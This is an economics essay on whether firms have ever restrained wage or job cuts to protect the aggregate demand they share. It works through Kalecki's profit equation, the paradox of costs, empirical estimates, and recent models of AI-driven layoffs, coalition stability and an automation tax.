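# Have Firms Ever Held Back Cost Cutting to Protect the Demand They All Depend On?

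## What would count as a firm internalising the demand effect of its cost cutting?

Workers spend most of their wages on things that other firms sell, so a firm that cuts pay or jobs saves money while most of the lost sales fall on other firms. If many firms cut at the same time, all of them may have fewer customers. Employers, unions and governments argued about this during the Depression of the 1930s, when wages and sales fell together. The argument has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), which gives firms a new way to shrink their payrolls, and economists have begun to model what happens to sales if all firms use it.

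Wages are also a source of spending, but it is unclear whether firms have ever kept wages or jobs up to protect the spending they all depend on, and whether governments had to push them into it. Plenty of firms have paid more than they had to for many different reasons, so answering the question requires a fairly strict definition of what counts as protecting demand.

Marx observed in the *Grundrisse* (1857–58) that every capitalist wants to hold down his own workers' wages but would like all other capitalists' workers to buy as much as possible of what he sells. Marx thought this created an illusion, in which each employer sees those other workers as customers and forgets that their employers are holding down their wages too.

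An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and does not enter the actor's own accounts, such as the harm that factory smoke does to neighbours. The demand effect of cost cutting is an externality because when one firm cuts wages or jobs, its workers spend less and other firms' sales fall. Blanchard and Kiyotaki, in *Monopolistic Competition, Aggregate Demand Externalities and Real Effects of Nominal Money*, used the phrase "aggregate demand externality" for a related problem with prices, where aggregate demand is total spending on goods and services in an economy. *The Efficiency of Investment in the Presence of Aggregate Demand Spillovers* applies the same reasoning to investment. A firm's profit raises incomes and so raises other firms' profits, but firms ignore this when they decide what to build, and under reasonable conditions they build too little.

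### The sum that one firm does

Suppose a firm with 1 percent of its market's sales cuts its payroll by $100. The effect on demand is largest if the laid-off workers find no other job, have no savings or benefits, and used to spend all their wages in this market. Sales across the market then fall by $100. The firm saves $100 and loses $1 in sales, while its rivals lose $99 in sales and save nothing. More realistically, if the workers used to spend $80 of the $100 in this market, the firm loses $0.80 in sales and its rivals lose $79.20.

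If a hundred such firms make the same cut, each saves 100 but loses 1 from its own cut and 99 from the others' cuts, which cancels the saving. Whether total profits fall depends on matters the example leaves out, such as what owners do with the money they save. No single firm can gain by refusing to cut. If it keeps its payroll up while the others cut, it loses the 99 anyway and gives up the 100. If the others hold back, it does best by cutting, as a free rider that benefits from their restraint.

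One percent is a generous figure for most firms. Azar and Vives (2021), in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure*, point out that neither General Motors nor Walmart ever employed more than 1 percent of the American workforce. A firm's share of the workforce can differ from its share of sales, and a big retailer probably gets more than 1 percent of what its own staff spend, since many of them shop where they work. But a firm would have to get back nearly all of that spending before cost cutting became unprofitable.

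That last point has a formal version. d'Aspremont, Dos Santos Ferreira and Gérard-Varet (1989), in *Unemployment in a Cournot Oligopoly Model with Ford Effects*, studied a market in which a few firms sell the same product and each knows that its payroll feeds its customers' spending. They called this feedback the Ford effect, because they thought Henry Ford was probably the first entrepreneur to describe it in print. In their model, a firm that pays out one more dollar in wages without producing any more gets back

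s × c ÷ e

dollars in revenue, where s is the firm's share of the market, c is the part of an extra dollar that people spend on the product, and e is the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent). They assume that c is smaller than 1 and smaller than e. So the firm always gets back less than the dollar, even when s is 1 and it has the market to itself. With a share of 1 percent, c at 0.8 and e at 1, it gets back less than a cent, and no firm in the model ever keeps a worker it does not need. Most economic models leave the Ford effect out altogether, an omission that d'Aspremont, Dos Santos Ferreira and Gérard-Varet (1996), in *On the Dixit-Stiglitz Model of Monopolistic Competition*, considered defensible where there are many firms.

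A firm internalises the demand effect of its cost cutting when it acts as if it bore the whole loss, including the 99 that falls on others. A firm that notices only its own Ford effect has not done this, because it counts only the 1 that it loses itself. A firm that internalises the effect may still cut costs. If workers spend 80 of their 100 in the market, a firm that counted every lost sale as its own would still come out 20 ahead and might make the cut. If the workers quickly found better-paid jobs elsewhere, there would be no loss to count. So neither a layoff nor a generous wage proves whether a firm took the demand effect into account. A firm can also internalise the effect partially, by giving others' losses some but not full weight.

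Shared ownership could in theory lead firms to internalise this effect without any goodwill. Someone who owns a little of every company gains when one of them cuts its payroll but loses if the others' sales fall as a result. In the model of Azar and Vives, managers serve their shareholders' interests across everything those shareholders own, so a firm deciding whether to hire considers the extra spending in other industries only if its owners also hold shares there. Three asset managers with such broad holdings, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold the largest block of shares in almost 90 percent of S&P 500 companies. Workers do not necessarily gain, however. In the model, common ownership within one industry lowers employment and wages. Common ownership across the whole economy can raise them, but only if people's willingness to work responds strongly to pay compared with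 how readily customers switch between industries' products. The model shows what owners' interests imply, and it would take a different kind of evidence to show that managers act on those interests.

### Four questions for any case

In practice the evidence consists of historical cases in which a firm raised its wages, or an industry agreed not to cut them, and somebody explained why. Four questions help sort these cases.

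1. Did the firm or group bear a cost it had no private reason to bear?
2. Was demand the stated reason at the time?
3. Did the restraint survive when rivals cut?
4. Was state action compelled, urged or absent?

The question about cost matters most and is the hardest to answer, because it requires comparing what the firm did with what it would have done purely in its own interest. Figures on staff turnover and output per worker help, as does knowing whether the firm cut bonuses or hours while it held the hourly rate. Workers' total take-home pay is what supports demand, and a firm can shrink its payroll without cutting wage rates.

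Stated reasons are weaker evidence, since an employer who wants good publicity will talk about the nation's purchasing power whether or not it influenced the decision. They still matter, because if nobody mentioned demand when the decision was made and the explanation appeared only years later in a memoir or speech, the claim that demand was the motive is doubtful. A firm that pays well only while its rivals do has not shown that it would resist the temptation to cut wages when they cut theirs.

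State action covers law, subsidy and official pressure. A firm's restraint is compelled when a law or binding order punishes refusal, and urged when officials ask, press or pay but the firm can still say no. If neither applies, state action is absent. A subsidy counts as urging, but it also affects whether restraint cost the firm anything, because a subsidised firm may be giving up nothing. A request from an official who also awards contracts is close to compulsion, and can be graded by what happened to the firms that declined.

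### Motives that look the same from outside

The most common private reason for paying well is that it raises the firm's own profits. An efficiency wage is a wage above the market rate that covers its own cost through lower turnover, more effort or better recruits. If a firm raises pay by 10 percent and gets 15 percent more work, each unit of work costs about 4 percent less. *Efficiency Wage Theories* (Katz, 1986) shows that the firm should keep raising pay until a further 1 percent increase brings exactly 1 percent more effort. This calculation does not include any effect on other firms' customers. Ford's famous 1914 wage rise to five dollars a day may have been an efficiency wage.

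*Voluntary Minimum Wages* (Derenoncourt and Weil, 2024) used payroll records covering about 18 million American hourly workers to follow 20 company-wide wage floors at five very large retailers. Where a retailer adopted a $15 floor, its average hourly pay rose by about 10 percent, and fewer workers left for other companies; the largest estimate is a fall of about 13 percent. The retailers therefore got some benefit from the raises, though the study does not show that it covered the full cost. An earlier version, based on job advertisements, had found large effects on other employers' wages, but Derenoncourt and Weil traced them to a statistical artefact and withdrew the finding. The published version, *Voluntary Minimum Wages* (2025), reports effects on other employers that were small and often negligible, which weakens the hope that one firm's raises can lift pay across a whole market.

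Morale is a closely related motive, and it matters most in a slump. The economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 business people, labour leaders and advisers during the recession of the early 1990s to find out why so few firms were cutting pay. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary, *Cutting Workers' Pay Isn't Worth the Savings, Says Economist* (1999), managers resisted cuts even at companies in danger of closing, because they expected resentful workers to cost them more in lost output than the cut would save. In *Why Not Cut Pay?*, Bewley adds that they feared trouble hiring and keeping workers. To an outside observer, a recession in which most firms refuse to cut wages looks much like one in which employers are protecting one another's sales.

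Fear of unions can also keep wages high. Katz notes that some large non-union companies have kept wages high as part of an explicit strategy for keeping unions out, and that unionised firms may pay a premium to avoid strikes. It is unclear how much this matters across the economy. Farber's preferred estimates in *Nonunion Wage Rates and the Threat of Unionization* show very little link between non-union pay and the likelihood of unionisation, but the paper found stronger signs of one in industries that the government deregulated around 1980, where regulation had been central to union strength.

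Shutting out low-wage rivals is the motive most easily confused with collective restraint. If the big firms in an industry can afford a high wage and the small ones cannot, an agreement that everybody must pay it will drive the small ones out of business. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1965), a small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large operators had conspired to end overproduction by imposing their 1950 wage agreement on every company, whether or not it could pay. On paper, the scheme would have been an industry-wide commitment to good wages. The Court held that such a conspiracy, if proved, would not be exempt from antitrust law.

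### A mixed case

Amazon's 2018 wage rise shows how these motives can mix. In *New $15 minimum wage is effective beginning this November 1*, Amazon announced higher pay for more than 250,000 American employees, urged competitors to follow and promised to lobby for a higher federal minimum. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said, "We listened to our critics." Fortune (2019) reported that six months later Bezos was daring rival retailers to pay $16. In 2021 Amazon backed a bill for a $15 federal minimum and gave demand as one reason. It said that its workers had spent their raises on things like car repairs, that the money had passed quickly to local businesses, and that small firms would gain from more spending. In the same statement, it said the $15 wage was good for business and that applications for hourly jobs had more than doubled in the month after the raise.

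The pay rise cost Amazon money, but Amazon also phased out stock grants and incentive pay for these workers (though it said their total pay still rose significantly), and it gained recruits in a tight labour market. It gave demand as a reason in 2021, when it was supporting a law, but in its 2018 announcement it talked about critics and leadership. Rivals were raising pay at the time, so the policy did not have to withstand wage cutting by them. The federal government had left its minimum wage at $7.25 since 2009, so federal action was absent, though Derenoncourt and Weil describe years of pressure on large employers from unions and the Fight for $15 campaign. Amazon could have done all this without giving any weight to other firms' sales.

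The lobbying may have been meant to hurt competitors. A commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, called it a way of "raising rivals' costs", and Business Insider cited experts who expected a $15 federal minimum to hurt Walmart and help Amazon. But the lobbying doesn't settle the motive, because an employer who wanted to protect demand, and understood that competitors could free-ride on its higher wages, would ask for the same law. Business for a Fair Minimum Wage (2018), an employers' group, gave both reasons for a higher federal minimum in one sentence, saying it would "strengthen consumer demand" and level the playing field among businesses. Better evidence of motive is what a firm pays before the law binds its competitors, and whether it earns that money back.

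### Why the motive matters

Even if workers get the same money either way, a firm's reason for paying well helps predict whether it will continue. A firm that pays well for private reasons stops when those reasons go, such as when the threat of a union fades or critics find another target. Derenoncourt and Weil liken the spread of company wage floors in 2021 and 2022 to an arms race for workers at a time when many were quitting, and such a race ends when workers stop quitting.

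In one version of the efficiency wage theory that Katz describes, high pay works because workers fear losing a good job, so employers can offer less when unemployment rises or other firms pay less. This private reason for restraint therefore weakens in a slump, when the demand effect is most damaging. By contrast, concern for morale kept Bewley's managers from cutting pay in a recession. But morale and efficiency wages are mainly reasons to avoid cutting the wage rate of workers who stay. In the simplest model Katz presents, a firm hit by falling prices keeps its wage the same and employs fewer people.

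The same limit applies to jobs that a machine can take over. An employer who pays well to get effort and loyalty no longer needs either for a task that software does, so it can cut the job and still pay the remaining staff well. Only an employer who cared about what the dismissed worker would have spent at other firms would still have a reason to hesitate.

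## When does cost cutting by every firm reduce every firm's profit?

When a hundred firms each save 100 in wages and each lose 100 in sales, total sales rise again if the owners spend the saving but stay down if they leave it in the bank. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki built a theory of profits on this point in the 1930s and summarized it in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics* (1968).

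### Profits equal what owners spend

Take an economy with no government and no foreign trade, in which workers spend everything they earn and no unsold goods pile up. All income is either wages or profits. All spending is either workers' consumption, capitalists' consumption or investment, which means new machines, buildings and equipment. Total income equals total spending, so

wages + profits = workers' consumption + capitalists' consumption + investment.

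Workers spend all their wages, so wages and workers' consumption cancel out:

profits = investment + capitalists' consumption.

Kalecki derived this by dividing the economy into departments, as Marx had. One makes investment goods, another makes consumer goods for capitalists, and a third makes wage goods, the things workers buy. Workers in the wage-goods department buy goods worth exactly their own wages. Workers in the other two departments buy the rest of its output, which is worth the department's profit. So profits in wage goods equal wages in the other two departments. Adding the other two departments' profits to both sides gives the equation above.

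An equation does not show which side determines the other. Kalecki argued that firms' owners can decide how much to invest and consume next year, but not how much they will sell or earn. This year's investment follows from orders firms placed earlier, and owners' consumption lags behind their profits. In any short period, then, owners' spending comes first and profits adjust to it. Output adjusts too, and equals owners' spending divided by the profit share (the part of output that goes to profits).

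Suppose investment and capitalists' consumption add up to 40, and wages are 60 percent of output. Profits are then 40, the remaining 40 percent of output, so output is 100. Now every firm cuts wages without cutting prices, until wages are only 50 percent of output. Capitalists still spend 40, so profits are still 40. But that is now half of output, so output has fallen to 80 and wages have fallen from 60 to 40. The firms have gained nothing, because their total sales fell by the same 20 that they saved on wages.

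Total profit falls only when owners spend less. If weak sales lead them to cut investment by 5, profits fall to 35 and output to 70. If they instead spend 10 more, profits rise to 50 and output stays at 100. In *Monopoly, Inequality, and the Economy*, Blecker (2024) lets owners spend a fixed fraction of their profits and still finds that a higher profit share lowers output. His algebra also implies that total profit does not change.

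There can be large gains and losses even when the total doesn't change. Suppose investment is 30 of the 40, capitalists' consumption is the other 10, and the wage share is the same in every department.

| Department | Output before the cut | Profit before | Output after the cut | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment goods | 30 | 12 | 30 | 15 |
| Capitalists' consumer goods | 10 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
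| Wage goods | 60 | 24 | 40 | 20 |
| All firms | 100 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Machine makers sell to other firms, so they keep their customers when wages fall, and they pay their own workers less. Firms that sell to workers lose a sixth of their profit. A chip maker and a supermarket chain therefore have opposite interests in a general round of wage cuts and are unlikely to agree on preventing one. Bhaduri and Marglin (1990), in *Unemployment and the real wage*, similarly thought that if higher wages squeezed profits unevenly, a high-wage policy might fail because capitalists disagreed about it.

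All of this depends on firms keeping the money they save by cutting wages. If competition forces prices down as fast as wages, workers can buy as much as before, and the wage share and output do not change.

### Older versions of the argument

Workers made this argument long before economists put it into equations. Bhaduri and Marglin quote an 1817 resolution by framework knitters in Leicester, who made stockings on hand-driven machines. The knitters declared that to cut wages in order to undersell foreign manufacturers "is to gain one customer abroad and lose two at home".

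Marx was more sceptical that workers' spending could support profit. In the *Grundrisse*, alongside his remark that each capitalist hopes other capitalists' workers will spend freely, he cited Malthus for the view that profit on a good requires demand from somebody besides the worker who made it. If workers were the only customers, firms could at most recover the wages they had paid. In Kalecki's equation, the other customers are the capitalists themselves.

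Keynes gave the best-known analysis of a general wage cut in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Economists of the time could work out how many more people one industry would hire at a lower wage, because a wage cut in one industry barely changes total spending. They then applied the same reasoning to all industries at once. Keynes objected that this assumed total spending would stay fixed, which was the point in dispute.

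He argued that each employer sees his own costs fall, overlooks the effect on demand, and hires more people to produce more. The extra output creates extra income, but people save part of it. Unless investment rises enough to make up the difference, sales fall short of what employers expected and employment drops back to where it was. But a cut confined to one firm or industry, he wrote, "is always advantageous to an individual entrepreneur or industry".

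Keynes thought general wage cuts could sometimes help, by raising exports or by convincing people that wages had hit bottom and it was time to invest. They could also lower interest rates by reducing the amount of cash people needed. But if people expected further cuts, they would put off spending, and falling prices would make existing debts harder to repay, perhaps bankrupting indebted firms. On balance, he preferred steady money wages to wages that fell a little whenever unemployment rose.

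### The paradox of costs

In Kalecki's calculation, a general wage cut leaves total profit at 40 as long as owners keep spending 40. But firms with idle machines have little reason to order new ones, and in 1981 the British economist Robert Rowthorn published a model that took this into account.

In the example already given, suppose firms cut investment by 1 for every 6 they lose in sales. When wages fall from 60 to 50 percent of output, output and sales fall by 30 to 70, investment falls by 5, and profits fall from 40 to 35. Under what is called the paradox of costs, profits return to 40 if all firms raise wages back to 60 percent of output, even though any one firm would have lost money by raising its wages alone.

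Dammerer, List and colleagues (2024), in *Macroeconomic effects of a declining wage share*, set out the general version. Investment has a basic level g, and rises with the profit rate (profit as a percentage of capital) by a factor a and with the use of existing capacity by a factor b. If capitalists save a fraction s of their profits and h is the profit share, the profit rate works out as

g ÷ (s − a − b/h).

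When b is above zero, a rise in h shrinks b/h, so the denominator grows and the profit rate falls. In this case, a general wage cut always reduces profits in the model. If b is zero, investment does not depend on capacity use and the profit rate does not change, as in Kalecki's example.

Bhaduri and Marglin thought the model's result came from the way it described investment. A firm with high margins and half its machines idle can have the same profit rate as a firm with low margins and a full order book, but it is much less likely to build another factory. They therefore let investment depend separately on the profit share and on capacity use. A wage cut then encourages investment by raising margins and discourages it by weakening sales.

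The worked example shows how much the result depends on the strength of the first effect. In the table, output starts at 100 and profits at 40, and the wage share again falls from 60 to 50 percent.

| Investment added by better margins | Output | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 35 |
| 5 | 85 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 12 | 106 | 53 |

In the last row, demand is profit-led, meaning that shifting income from wages to profits raises total spending. In the first two rows demand is wage-led, but total profit falls only in the first. In the second, investment rises by 5, so profits go up even though output falls by 15 percent. Extra investment of a little over 3 would be enough to bring profits back to 40.

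So wage-led demand is not sufficient for the paradox of costs. Bhaduri and Marglin's condition requires investment to respond proportionally more to capacity in use than to the profit share. In a closed economy where capitalists save a fixed fraction of their profits, this means that cost cutting by every firm lowers total profit exactly when it lowers total investment.

Foreign trade weakens the paradox further, because foreign customers' incomes do not depend on the wages that home firms pay. If lower wages make a country's goods cheaper abroad, exports can make up for what workers at home no longer buy. Bhaduri and Marglin pointed out that a country that depends heavily on trade can behave as if it were profit-led even when its domestic demand is wage-led. They added that not all countries can run a trade surplus at once. Keynes thought trade explained why faith in wage cuts was stronger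 in Britain than in the United States, which was much closer to a closed economy.

### Estimates of wage-led and profit-led demand

Dammerer and colleagues pooled 578 estimates from 33 studies, covering 59 countries and regions and up to 163 years. On average, domestic demand was wage-led, while total demand, which includes foreign trade, was profit-led. They found mixed evidence that journals had favoured profit-led results. Correcting for this weakened the result for total demand or made it too small to distinguish from zero.

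Much of the disagreement is about method. Some economists estimate separately how the wage share affects consumption, investment and net exports, then add up the results. They often find that domestic demand is wage-led, but they usually treat the wage share as given, although booms and slumps change it. Others estimate demand and the wage share together, allowing each to influence the other, and tend to find that demand is profit-led. These models have few control variables, however, and don't show which kind of spending changed. Vechsuruck used this approach on 81 countries in *A global race to the bottom* and found profit-led demand in the short run in both rich and developing countries.

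Lima and Marques (2026), in *Estimating a simultaneous-equations spatial panel model of demand and distribution*, applied a version of it to the 27 countries of the European Union from 1998 to 2024, allowing each country's wages and output to affect its neighbours. When a country's wage share rose, both it and its neighbours used less of their productive capacity at first. Over longer periods the effect turned positive, mainly through the neighbours. The short-run effect on neighbours is hard to explain by competitiveness, since more expensive German labour should help Dutch exporters. Production chains that cross borders might explain it.

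Dominy (2024) separated fast and slow movements in data from 20 countries and found a similar pattern in most of them. The wage share and growth moved in opposite directions in the short run and together in the long run.

Bhaduri and Marglin expected the reverse. They reasoned that workers spend less as soon as wages are cut, while firms take time to decide on new factories, so the harm from a wage cut should appear before any benefit. One possible reason for the mismatch appears in a technical note they wrote. Firms keep some permanent staff whatever their sales, so in a slump those wages take up a larger part of a smaller income. The wage share then rises as output falls, even though wages did not cause the slump. Lima and Marques use statistical methods designed to remove this kind of reverse influence and still find the short-run effect, which makes it harder to dismiss. Heise, discussing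 another recent study of the European Union, considers the question unsettled for most countries.

Openness to trade explains some of the differences between countries. Oyvat, Elgin and Oztunalı examined 41 countries from 1961 to 2011 and found that those more open to trade were less likely to be wage-led. Lima and Marques describe a 2016 study by Özlem Onaran and Thomas Obst, which found that Austria, Belgium, Denmark and Ireland could each gain from lowering their wage share alone, but that a simultaneous fall across fifteen EU countries reduced the group's total output. Countries can therefore be tempted to cut labour costs to win customers from their neighbours, as firms are to win them from rivals.

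Even where demand is estimated to be wage-led, the effect is mostly too small to produce the paradox of costs. In the worked example, a ten-point cut in the wage share has to reduce output by 20 percent before profits stop rising, or about 2 percent for each point. For domestic demand, the average effect in the studies that Dammerer and colleagues pooled was 0.27, and the upper end of their typical range was 0.8. If these figures are percentages of demand per point of the wage share, as is usual in this literature, doubling the higher one to allow for further rounds of spending would still leave it below 2. On this evidence, firms as a group have usually gained from a lower wage share, even when their sales suffered. But the estimates come from gradual changes, and a sudden one could have a different effect, particularly if it made firms afraid to invest.

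### Layoffs in one town

In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (2020), Christina Gathmann, Ines Helm and Uta Schönberg studied how mass layoffs by a large employer affected nearby firms in Germany. The surrounding regions went on to lose many more jobs than the employer had cut, and firms in the employer's broad industry suffered most. This suggests that the main cause was broken links between similar firms, such as shared suppliers and skilled workers, rather than lower consumer spending, which should have hurt shops and restaurants most.

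Workers under 50 lost no employment on average because many of them moved to jobs elsewhere, so some of the spending lost in one town must have reappeared in another. Local losses can also overstate national ones because a central bank can cut interest rates when spending falls nationwide, but doesn't do so for a single town.

### When something else restores the spending

The main objection to the argument is that the lost spending comes back by other routes. Laid-off workers find new jobs. Firms that compete on price pass their savings on to customers, who can then spend more on other things. If spending still falls short, the central bank can cut interest rates until firms and households borrow enough to make up the difference. Where these mechanisms work quickly, layoffs do not reduce overall demand, so a firm that keeps unneeded workers protects nobody's sales.

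Governments also automatically replace some of the lost spending. When Kalecki's equation includes government, a budget deficit adds to profits just as investment does. If owners' spending has fallen to 35 and the state borrows 5 to pay unemployment benefits, profits are back at 40. By 1968 Kalecki thought that government spending, especially on arms, had done a lot to keep capitalist economies busy, though in a 1943 essay he had argued that business would resist lasting full employment for political reasons.

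Interest rates are the most important of these mechanisms in current work on AI. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies an economy in which workers spend all their income and capitalists save a larger part of theirs as they get richer. Machines can do some of the tasks in production, and advances in AI let them do more. In the paper's numerical example, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43 percent.

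Suppose the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was. Income moves to people who spend less of it, so demand drops. Weak sales also discourage investment, cancelling the boost automation would otherwise give it. In the long run output falls to 40/43 of its old level, from 100 to about 93, even though the economy could now produce 10 percent more. Capital owners get 43 percent of 93, which is 40, the same as at the start, while workers' income falls from 60 to 53. This much more elaborate model gives Kalecki's result, in which sales fall, profits stay flat and workers bear the whole loss.

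Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity. Firms that do not automate lose sales, and firms that do can also lose sales if AI saves them too little to offset the fall in demand. Fornaro and Wolf write that profits fall too, but in their equations competition leaves firms no profit beyond the return on capital, and total capital income stays the same. Because of the slump, owners as a group gain nothing from automation, but they do not lose income either.

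If the central bank instead does whatever it takes to keep everybody employed, the same technology produces a boom led by investment, because firms have to buy the machines. Workers' consumption falls at first, then rises above its old level once the extra capital has raised output. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and they call their numbers highly speculative. They also acknowledge that the prospect of faster growth from AI could raise investment and capitalists' consumption without help from policy.

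Inflation would be an early limit on the central bank's power. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut money wages, so real wages fall through rising prices. A central bank that allows no extra inflation has to accept lost output and jobs for a time.

A central bank also can't aim a rate cut at only the part of the economy that AI affects. In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) model one sector that uses AI and another that doesn't. In their model, a rate cut big enough to restore jobs in the AI-using sector overheats the other one. Restoring full employment takes a cut of 1.48 percentage points when AI makes workers more productive at the tasks they already do, and 3.34 points when it takes over tasks and raises output by the same amount. Brault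 and colleagues add that fully protecting jobs this way may delay a shift of workers that has to happen eventually.

The other limit is the zero lower bound, the point near zero below which central banks cannot easily push interest rates. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, interest rates rise at first, while firms are buying machines, then have to fall because workers' spending is weak. If the necessary rate drops below zero, the central bank cannot cut rates far enough, and the economy enters a lasting slump with low investment.

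Their remedy is an employment subsidy funded by a tax on capitalists. The subsidy makes labour cheaper, which holds down inflation, and gives workers more to spend. In a slump at the zero lower bound, this extra spending encourages firms to invest, but at full employment it forces the central bank to raise interest rates, and investment falls.

Voluntary restraint by firms would probably have a similar effect, since keeping unneeded staff or raising pay also moves income from owners to workers. Restraint mostly changes who does the spending while the central bank has room to adjust interest rates, but it can raise total sales when rates can go no lower. Short-term interest rates in the United States were close to zero for much of the 1930s, the decade when American officials pressed firms hardest to keep wages up.

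## Can firms gain by holding back alone or as a group?

When interest rates cannot fall any further, a firm that keeps unneeded staff can raise total sales, but it pays their wages while other firms get most of the benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled this choice for firms deciding how much work to hand over to AI. In their model, firms lay off more people than is good for their own profits, even though each can foresee the effect on sales.

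### The layoff trap

N identical firms in one sector each start with one worker per task. A worker costs the wage w and AI does the same task for c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and fitting AI into the business gets more expensive as they automate more, at a rate set by k.

Laid-off workers make up part of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend only part of their income on this sector's goods. So each automated task costs the sector some sales, which the model calls ℓ:

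ℓ = w × (share of lost income not made up) × (share of income spent in the sector).

The firms go on producing as much as before, and the price drops until customers' smaller budgets can buy all of it. Every firm therefore loses the same amount of revenue, whichever firm did the laying off. If a firm automates a fraction a of its tasks, and the average across all firms is m, then its profit for each worker it started with is

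s × a − ℓ × m − (k ÷ 2) × a²

above what it would earn if nobody automated.

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task, so s is 0.7. If laid-off workers make up 30 percent of their lost pay, and workers spend half their income in the sector, ℓ is 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Let N be 7 and k be 1. When one firm automates one more task, it saves 0.7 and loses 0.05 in sales, a seventh of 0.35. The other six firms lose the remaining 0.30. The firm carries on until the rising cost of integration uses up its gain, which happens at

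(s − ℓ/N) ÷ k = 0.65.

If the seven firms chose a common rate to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole 0.35 and stop at

(s − ℓ) ÷ k = 0.35.

So each firm replaces 65 percent of its workers, when 35 percent would be best for all the firms. Each earns a profit of 1.63 percent of its original payroll but could have earned 6.13 percent.

Automating at a rate of 0.65 is each firm's dominant strategy, meaning it is the firm's best choice whatever the others do. If all seven firms promise to stop at 0.35 and one breaks the promise, that firm earns 0.1063 instead of 0.0613. If the other six have already gone to 0.65 and one firm stays at 0.35, it loses 0.0288 instead of earning 0.0163. Holding back lowers the firm's profit by 0.045 in both cases, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales without changing what it saves by automating one more task. Even if the firms agree about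 where this leads, none has a reason to automate less, so talk alone does not change what they do.

The trap is worst when integration costs nothing, laid-off workers find no other income, and workers spend everything they earn in the sector. Then ℓ is 1 and every firm automates everything, though each ends up 0.3 per worker worse off than if none had automated. That loss equals what the firms pay for the AI, because the wages they save and the sales they lose cancel out, as in Kalecki's example. In the model, none of the money paid to the AI supplier comes back to the sector as spending.

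With fewer firms, each one bears more of the loss it causes. Two firms would each automate 52.5 percent of their tasks, and a hundred would each automate almost 70 percent. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent without any agreement. This is compatible with d'Aspremont and colleagues' model, in which even a monopolist never keeps a worker it does not need, because dropping an idle worker saves the whole wage, while replacing a useful one means paying for AI and its integration. When those costs are close to the wage, even a small loss of sales can make it more profitable to keep the worker.

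A firm loses more by holding back when AI is more capable. If AI also produces more per task than a worker did, a firm that automates faster than its rivals takes a larger share of the market. All firms try this, so the gains cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

### How large a group would hold together

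A group of M firms that maximised its joint profit would choose an automation rate of (s − Mℓ/N) ÷ k, because together its members bear M/N of the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive this rate in the March version of the paper and conclude that only a group containing every firm would reach the joint optimum. They do not calculate which smaller groups would last. The figures below are new calculations from their profit equation, using the same numbers as before. Firms outside the group always choose a rate of 0.65, and when a member leaves, the remaining members switch to the rate that maximises the smaller group's joint profit.

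| Firms in the group | Members' automation rate | Profit of each member | Profit of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.0613 | 0.0913 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.0475 | 0.0663 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.0363 | 0.0463 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.0275 | 0.0313 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.0213 | 0.0213 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.0175 | 0.0163 |
| None | 0.65 | 0.0163 | |

Four firms acting together earn 0.0275 each, compared with 0.0163 if no firms cooperate. But any one of them would earn 0.0313 by leaving, so the group shrinks to three. Each member then earns 0.0213 whether it stays or leaves, while the four firms outside the group earn 0.0313 each. The sector's total profit rises by about a quarter as much as it would if all seven firms cooperated.

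Algebraically, the largest stable group has three members however many firms there are, as long as all the automation rates stay between 0 and 1. With a hundred firms, the three members would each automate 0.7 percentage points less than the other firms and gain almost nothing.

Economists had studied the same problem in pollution treaties. In *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked which agreements would last without a court to enforce them, meaning that no member would want to leave and no outsider would want to join. He found that such an agreement could have many members only when countries gained little more by cooperating than by acting separately.

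The seven firms could threaten to abandon the agreement if any firm left. A firm that left would then earn 0.0163 instead of 0.0613, so it would stay. But if one left anyway, the other six would earn 0.0475 by keeping the agreement and 0.0163 by abandoning it, so they would probably not carry out the threat. A contract that took effect only if all seven signed would work better, provided a court could enforce it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that a court could, because a firm's rivals cannot see how much of its work it has automated. They also argue that repeated dealings do not help much, since rivals cannot easily punish a firm into rebuilding a department it has dismantled.

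Bargaining with a firm's own workers reduces layoffs. If firms had to pay severance of 0.2 per lost job, they would automate about 46 percent of their tasks instead of 65 percent. But the workers bargain over their own losses, and the other firms that will lose sales take no part. Sharing profits with workers reduces automation less. Even if every firm gave its workers all of its profit, automation would fall only to about 61 percent. No firm would share profits just to raise its own sales, because it would get back about 7 cents of each dollar it gave away.

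### A tax on automated tasks

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their actions do to others. In the worked example, the tax would be 0.30 per automated task, equal to the sales that the other six firms lose. Each firm would then choose an automation rate of 0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35 without any agreement. A general tax on profits would not change the best rate for a firm, because it takes the same fraction of profit at every rate. A universal basic income would not change it either, because it raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount.

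To tax automation, a government would need to know how much each firm had automated, though it can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals never see. A country acting alone might drive automation abroad. If AI also raises output per task, the tax has to be higher to cancel the race for market share.

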